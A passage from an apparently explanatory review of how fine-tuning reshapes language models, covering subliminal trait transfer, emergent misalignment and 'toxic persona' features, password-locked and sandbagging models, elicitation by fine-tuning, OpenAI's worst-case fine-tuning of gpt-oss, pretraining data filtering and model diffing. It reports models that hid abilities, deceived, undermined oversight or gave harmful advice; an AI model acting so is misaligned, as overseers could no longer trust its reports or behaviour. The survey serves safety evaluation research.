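The measurements fit this explanation. The gap of a single example correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on that example moved the model. When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the group's average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with its student's drift after 200 steps. Averaging over a group reduces noise, so some of this increase would occur under almost any explanation.

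Liu and colleagues got better evidence by adding a penalty that kept the student from drifting along the trait direction. The penalty cut the rate at which Qwen named owls after training from 30.7 to 1.7 per cent, and its rate of harmful answers from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. But drift doesn't always change behaviour. Llama drifted clearly towards whales but named them in only 0.6 per cent of answers, about the same as before training. Results also vary widely between runs. For tigers, Qwen's average rate was 16 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

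### Adapters and training settings

Most of these students were trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the adapters cause the effect. In their tests on Qwen, a preference for cats spread best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Smaller and larger adapters worked less well, and training all the weights instead removed the effect.

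The title is overstated, because Tang and colleagues got a preference to spread while training every weight of Pythia-160M. Qwen has almost 50 times as many parameters, though, so the result may not carry over to it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a dispute over one group's claim that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues used plain gradient descent, so their result is evidence against that claim.

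Training data can carry a trait even if a student trained on it doesn't pick the trait up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's trait from number data that had no visible effect on a student. When they changed the training, for example by updating only the embedding table (which turns each token into a list of numbers), students that had seemed immune acquired the trait. Ministral's apparent immunity may therefore depend on how the researchers trained it.

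### Teachers and students from different families

Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma as teacher and student. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences, and each student scored them and trained on the 10,000 with the largest preference gaps. The table shows how often the students then named owls.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
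| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Student models learned much more from a teacher of their own kind. Harmful answers followed the same pattern. The Qwen student's rate of harmful answers reached 45 per cent with a Qwen teacher but stayed below 1 per cent with the other teachers.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the two models must share their initialisation, the random weights a network has before pretraining. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models with versions that differ in initialisation, pretraining text or the order of that text. They compared how likely students and control students were to name the target animal across many training settings.

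| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different initialisation and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
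| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results exceed chance, so shared initialisation isn't necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which the student must move towards the teacher but doesn't cover other cases. However, the gains between different models are usually small, and the last column leaves out failed runs. Some of the largest gains also came from training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with Tang and colleagues', because the former measured the effect's strength under one fixed procedure and the latter tested whether it occurs at all.

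Transfer between model families is stronger when the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some with several billion parameters. In their experiments, the student writes ordinary text and the teacher scores every possible next word, including animal names, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. When the researchers left animal names out of the scoring, the effect fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes.

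Traits may also pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between unrelated models through filtered text. Developers often train on such text, so choosing a student with a different base model from its teacher gives only partial protection against the teacher's unwanted traits.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

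Betley, Tan and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that, on questions unrelated to code, the resulting models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was also lower, at 47.4 per cent.

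Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the flaws. The effect also depends on the model. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

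OpenAI researchers soon found that fine-tuning on code wasn't necessary to cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Bad advice in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same subjects did not. For instance, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

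The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of that training can't fully explain it. Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it became misaligned on other subjects. They suggest that training may draw on something the model already contains, because a reward carries so little information.

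Training on more realistic data had weaker effects. Bad answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they did become more likely to deceive and to undermine oversight. The strongest effects therefore come from uniformly bad, machine-written datasets that a developer would be unlikely to use by accident.

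### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the training had changed. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activity from the model underlying GPT-4o, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice.

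In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI selected 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activity as it writes. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The most effective, which OpenAI calls the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

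However, OpenAI notes that when steering was strong enough to cause misalignment, some answers were incoherent or broke off. Subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. A single feature can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that other features became less active during the harmful training, and that reactivating some of them also improved the models' behaviour.

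Independent work supports the basic finding. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

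### New behaviour without a new ability

Most of these side effects are changes in propensity rather than capability. GPT-4o could already write like a villain, since steering produced such text without changing any weights. Qwen named owls about 1 per cent of the time before training on the teacher's numbers. By Li and Liu's standard, the training elicited these behaviours.

These behaviours are still missing from the base model's test record. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues tested it, so those results would not have revealed the risk. More sampling helps less with side effects than with skills. Ten thousand answers from Qwen will include owls, tigers and whales, but they won't show which animal a future teacher will favour. That depends on the teacher and the data, so testers have to include both in the test or wait to test the derived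 model.

Subliminal learning can also make a model refuse less, which a tester could mistake for a new ability. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen initially refused 20 to 25 per cent of questions about politicians. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a favourite politician, it refused fewer questions and gave more valid answers.

### Traits that appear only under certain prompts

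Even a test of the derived model can miss a trait if the prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same prompt, it named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers. The figure was 13.0 per cent with no system prompt, and 0.9 per cent with Qwen's default prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. In a similar model trained with the default prompt, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. The preference had become linked to words that happened to be present throughout training.

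Emergent misalignment can depend on the topic of the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

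Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. The test prompt included an instruction to put the answer inside a Python string, which made harmless questions look a little like the training data.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

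Without the Python format, misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and below 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90 per cent insecure code. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have seen almost no misalignment in either model. Mixed data is more realistic than a dataset of only insecure code, although Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial.

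Later training on good data removes most of the misalignment. OpenAI reported that after training on 120 examples of secure code, a misaligned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 ordinary conversations, and their model still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python format, about ten times the rate without it. At that rate, a test of 100 answers has about a two-in-three chance of finding no misaligned ones. Secure code may work better because it teaches the model to behave well in the setting where it learned to behave badly, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

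Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on this data still gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a note added to the questions said the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The secure-code control stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone doesn't cause the misalignment. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent, so the original conclusion about this control holds fairly well for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.1.

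That control resembles inoculation prompting, a technique developers use to prevent emergent misalignment. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. When they repeated the instruction after training, 21.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. Using a model's own answers also substantially reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

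## Tests that fine-tune first: what evaluating the base model misses

A tester who has only a base model can fine-tune a copy of it for the ability in question and then test the copy. This takes more resources than prompting and requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, but it can bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed.

### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

A model's score with one prompt is a minimum for what it can do. A model that solves 40 per cent of a set of problems with one prompt might solve 60 per cent with another, and nobody can try every prompt. Even irrelevant details in a prompt can affect the answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

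A model can possess a capability without exhibiting it, a distinction much like the one between competence and performance. On one definition, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well on typical inputs. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability that the model possesses is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that works.

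Capabilities can be hidden by accident, but a company could also hide them from auditors on purpose, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions, or a model might sandbag, deliberately performing below its ability. Fine-tuning may reveal the capabilities in all of these cases because it changes the weights that produce the poor answers. Researchers know of few natural cases on which to test this, though, and a tester who finds no hidden capability can't tell whether there was one to find. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with capabilities they had hidden themselves.

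### Password-locked models

Researchers fine-tuned capable models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on examples that gave a strong answer when the prompt contained a secret password and an answer from a much weaker model, such as Pythia-1B, when it didn't. The finished model wrote good programs, for instance, only when the prompt included the password.

The researchers then tried to recover the ability through further training, without using the password. Since they knew how well the model performed with the password, they could tell how much of the hidden ability each method recovered. The main tasks were programming, competition maths, finding the mistake in a piece of code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

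On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. The theory of Excess Description Length predicts this pattern for a latent ability.

Training on one subject in the maths set also restored performance on the others, often even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked were less effective. A tester who wants to avoid hazardous material can therefore try demonstrations from a harmless neighbouring subject, but shouldn't rely on them.

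The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the answers came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often fell far short of their hidden level of ability, and adding more examples didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem will grow if models develop abilities beyond those of anyone who could write the demonstrations.

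### When testers can recognise a good answer but not write one

Testers without good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Greenblatt and colleagues used it on the password-locked models, without giving them the password, and recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding mistakes.

Reinforcement learning worked much less well for maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at maths, because the locked model then produced few correct solutions to reinforce. In an extreme version, the researchers trained models to produce random tokens whenever the password was missing, and reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The ability was present in both cases, so failing to elicit an ability doesn't show that a model lacks it.

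The remedy resembles the help that let reinforcement learning succeed on Manufactoria puzzles and chains of algebra problems. SFT on medium-quality demonstrations before reinforcement learning often produced high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

### How well do artificial locks represent real ones?

Fine-tuning created these locks, and other research suggests that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, which further training can easily undo. To check whether this made the locks unusually weak, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number needed was still small.

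Other differences are harder to test. A password is a simple condition, whereas a real model's performance might depend on its context in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the strong behaviour into the models, which may have made it easier to bring back than an ability left over from pretraining. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives the same warning about its own successful results with training, suggesting that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training or reasoning in context. Its experiments used only ten test models, and all the sandbagging ones came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

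Later work has mostly confirmed that fine-tuning works on artificial locks. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, in which Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering a model's internal activity could not. They recommended fine-tuning. The newer paper's own steering method, however, matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also recovered locked programming ability in three coding models.

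Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so if it recovers an ability, the tester can be more confident that the model already had it. However, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted method and a strong one.

Someone can also prepare a base model so that a behaviour stays dormant until another developer fine-tunes or compresses the model. Tests of the unmodified model would miss that behaviour.

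### Equal training for older and newer models

Models can also underperform simply because they have had little practice at the kind of task in a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and the word problems of GSM8K, and compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining.

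A fair comparison has to allow for how much computation went into each model. The researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − log c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, and C is pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Models start to do better than guessing at compute c, and α is how fast they improve beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average gap between the two groups at equal compute.

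The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. They also rewrote two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in MMLU's format. The table shows the size of the gap.

| Test | Gap before training | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
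| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the training, and some that had scored no better than guessing made double-digit improvements. The researchers reproduced the original gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models, then removed it by fine-tuning all of them.

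On the multiple-choice tests, the models differed mostly in how well they handled the format. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers, the gap on MMLU almost vanished without any extra training. The older models apparently had about as much of the tested knowledge as newer ones trained with similar compute, but were worse at picking a letter. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 maths examples could substantially improve a model's mathematical ability.

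Scores before fine-tuning poorly predicted scores after it. The Pythia models initially did no better than guessing on either test, while Qwen 1.5 did well. After equal fine-tuning, Pythia, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 all improved with computation in much the same way. Ruling out Pythia as a starting point for a capable derived model because of its initial scores would have been a mistake.

Newer models gained less from the extra training, so testing them without fine-tuning may now be more accurate for popular benchmarks. That offers little reassurance about hazardous skills, because developers have less reason to train for them in pretraining.

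### Using fine-tuning to predict larger models

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Small models do no better than guessing, and scores begin to rise only beyond a certain size. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning moves this point towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. They used the pattern to estimate when larger models would succeed with only a prompt.

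They measured each model's strength by its pretraining loss, L, which is lower for better models, and fitted

accuracy = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0)

E(D) = k × (ln D)^a + E0

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss below which a model fine-tuned on D examples starts to beat guessing. B is the score before that point, and A sets how fast the score rises afterwards. The values k, a and E0 describe how the threshold moves as D grows. To predict the result of prompting, the researchers set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

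Suppose k is 0.005, a is 2 and E0 is 1.7. The threshold is then about 1.71 with five examples and about 1.89 with 500. A model with a loss of 1.8 would do no better than guessing when prompted with five examples, but would start to succeed after training on 500. A model with a loss below 1.71 could do the task from the prompt alone.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved during its pretraining, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one (a nat is a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits). They then left out the strongest of the small models to test how far ahead they could predict. On MMLU and GSM8K, their predictions worked with models trained on roughly a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared. On the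 other two tests, of common sense and grammar, they needed models trained on about half of that computation.

They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. With a prompt alone, LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems. The formula predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The researchers couldn't check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

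Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same shift in a much wider range of models. After training on 64,000 task examples, models began to beat guessing on MMLU with about 1/23 of the pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M instead of Pythia 6.9B. This supports the claim that fine-tuning moves the threshold, but it doesn't test the forecasts.

Predicting an ability two to four times the computation ahead gives little warning, because computation grows by more than that between generations of large models. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted scores for models using 1,000 times the computation, though for abilities that had already begun to appear. Their own method may also fail for models trained differently, for example by distillation. But for anyone assessing derived models, the shift itself is more useful than the forecast, because it shows that a base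 model that scores no better than guessing may need only a few hundred examples to learn the task.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can derive models from it without asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious users can fine-tune such models to perform better at harmful tasks, although many users lack the skill or the motive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that worst-case assessments of open-weight models must include malicious fine-tuning.

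OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to test its worst-case risks before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They made versions of the model that almost never refused, and used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

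In biology, the training raised scores substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the human expert baseline. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and using a web browser. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

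On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on all but one, where it led by a point. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average across those four, the model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the training achieved little. The researchers used 264 challenges from security competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Scores on those rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which cyber training was unlikely to fix. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores.

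OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach this level in either field. The second reason for releasing gpt-oss was that another open model already matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests.

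Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is. This errs on the side of caution. However, gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, even before the extra training. That result deserves more weight than most because experts based the questions on their own unpublished protocols, so models were less likely to have seen the answers. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a little to what open models can do in biology.

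OpenAI's researchers list several ways in which they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, the tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release. However, it used its best training methods, which few attackers could have matched at the time.

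### How the gpt-oss comparison has aged

The comparison reflects the models available in August 2025. Even then, o3 was no longer the most capable model OpenAI had assessed in biology. The company had treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in that field a month earlier.

One reason for releasing gpt-oss was that it adds little to what other open models offer. That claim is probably stronger now, because the *Singapore Consensus* puts leading open models only several months behind the best closed ones, and newer open models have had more than a year to overtake gpt-oss. The other reason was that gpt-oss stayed below "High". That finding is less secure now, because anyone can still download the same weights and train them with better data, tools and teacher models than OpenAI had in 2025. Neither finding applies to newer open models, which need their own tests.

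Wallace and colleagues also recognise that comparing each release only with existing models can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, each can seem to add little risk even as the series reaches a dangerous level. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well.

### Removing knowledge before training

Fine-tuning easily restores an ability that is only hidden in a model, so developers might do better to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model entirely. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological threats. They measured the models' knowledge using questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

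The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

The multiple-choice questions were a poor measure at first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. So O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than guessing on this version. Their general abilities were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

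The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout the longest run, which lasted 10,000 steps. According to the paper, this was more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Full recovery would take more training, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount. The run took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and they think an attacker would find it harder to get good training data than enough computation.

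In another experiment, the researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. The two methods worked about equally well in tests before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, the models protected only by circuit breaking quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models did not. Two base models can therefore appear to lack the same knowledge in tests, yet one of them may regain it when a developer trains it for an unrelated purpose.

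When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could still use it to answer the questions, so a model with a search tool might not need to have learned the facts. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for propensities such as toxic language, which a model can express without specialised knowledge.

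Reducing the amount of hazardous text may not be enough. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same cut. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments differ from this one in many other ways, and their models were much smaller and less capable than gpt-oss, so it is unclear how well strict filtering would work at that scale.

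### Interpreting failure and success

If fine-tuning doesn't bring out an ability, the attempt may have been too weak, as it was when reinforcement learning largely failed on the locked maths models. Training can even make a model worse, as the SQL examples did in the OpenThoughts experiments, so a tester should compare several methods and report the best score.

With repeated sampling, a tester can calculate an upper limit on the success rate. No similar calculation exists for fine-tuning, because nobody can randomly sample from all the training methods others might use. The *Singapore Consensus* says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. O'Brien and colleagues describe results like theirs as only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

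Testers can check their method by hiding a known ability in a copy of the model and trying to recover it. If they fail, they have little reason to trust the method when it finds nothing in the original. Success is weaker evidence that the method works, since deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. Tests that use fine-tuning also miss what a model could gain from better tools or from a training run much larger than the tester can afford.

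If the ability appears after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have taught it. Snell and colleagues leave open whether their fine-tuning revealed latent abilities or sped up the development of new ones. The amount of data can help show which is more likely, since one demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, but hundreds of thousands of maths examples might teach it to solve word problems.

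How much this matters depends on who will have access to the model. If the developer releases the weights, other people can repeat the training, so an ability the tester taught at a realistic cost is still part of the risk. If users can only send prompts, the same result may overstate what they could get from the model.

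## Comparing a derived model with its base to find what changed

Testers who fine-tune a model before measuring it still have to decide which ability to look for. Benchmarks have the same limit, because they cover only what their writers thought to ask in advance. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) mentions GPT-4o, which became noticeably more flattering to its users in April 2025 than the previous version. Tests without questions about flattery would have missed the change.

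Programmers use a "diff" tool to list the lines that changed between two versions of a program, so that they don't have to check everything again. Model diffing applies the same idea to AI models. Researchers compare a derived model with its base and look for any consistent difference, without deciding beforehand what it should be. They can compare the models' answers, the probabilities the models give to words, their internal activity or their weights. Anyone who can use both models can compare answers, but comparing internal activity or weights requires copies of both models.

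### Reading pairs of answers

The method that needs the least access uses a language model to compare the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent both models 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences within each pair of answers. The researchers grouped similar differences automatically, and a language model turned each group into a claim such as "Model A uses more tables than Model B". A language model judge then checked each claim on 500 new requests.

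Each claim gets two scores. Frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the judge sees the behaviour more strongly in one answer than in the other. Accuracy is how often, in those pairs, the answer with the stronger behaviour comes from the model named in the claim. Earlier work combined the two into one number, which can give very different claims the same score. A claim that applies to 5 per cent of pairs and is always right gives a difference of 5 points between the models, and so does a claim that applies to every pair but is barely better than guessing, at 52.5 per cent accuracy.

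Kempf and colleagues tried the method on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice to cause emergent misalignment. The method correctly reported that the fine-tuned model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This claim applied to only 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4 per cent), but it identified the right model in all 17. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

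For comparison, the researchers adapted a method based on a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network OpenAI used to find persona features. They ran both models' answers through a third model and used the autoencoder to identify features that one model's answers activated more often than the other's. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the autoencoder method produced narrower claims. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method detected that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method detected more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed the change, which Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the older version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the newer one's.

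Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was female. They detected that its answers had become shorter and poorer, a real side effect of the fine-tuning, but they didn't detect the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to these requests, few of which gave it any reason to. They conclude that comparing answers can't replace a full safety audit.

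Rare behaviours can also be missed, because 1,000 answers may not include a single example. New capabilities can go unnoticed too, since ordinary users seldom ask for olympiad proofs or laboratory protocols. Testers can use more demanding prompts, but then they are again choosing where to look. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* leaves more of this choice to an auditing agent, a language model that searches for differences between two models and checks them itself.

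### Comparing predictions of the same text

A model's probabilities provide more information than its answers because they also cover words it did not write. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared how well two models predicted about 80 million words of existing text, including web pages, books and code. It described each word with 770 numbers. A separate model produced 768 of them to represent the word in its context, and the other two were the probabilities the compared models gave the word.

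Tjuatja and Neubig then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of similar words in similar contexts. They kept a group if one model's probabilities were typically at least 0.1 higher than the other's, or at least about 2.7 times as high. A language model labelled the groups, and when a label was bad, they corrected it or discarded the group.

The results show that an average can hide improvements on some kinds of text. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted this text worse overall than its base model, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. *BehaviorBox* still found types of dialogue that chat models predicted better than their base models. The evidence for the method is mostly qualitative, because nobody has a list of the true differences to check the groups against. Predicting a word well also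 does not show that a model can carry out a task.

### Finding words that training made more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for traces of training in text that has nothing to do with the training. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on documents about baking cakes, and both the base model and the derived model read the words "The weather today is". The probabilities of two possible next words might change as follows:

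| Next word | Probability before | Probability after | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.20 | 0.19 | −1.61 | −1.66 | −0.05 |
| cake | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | −11.51 | −8.52 | +3.00 |

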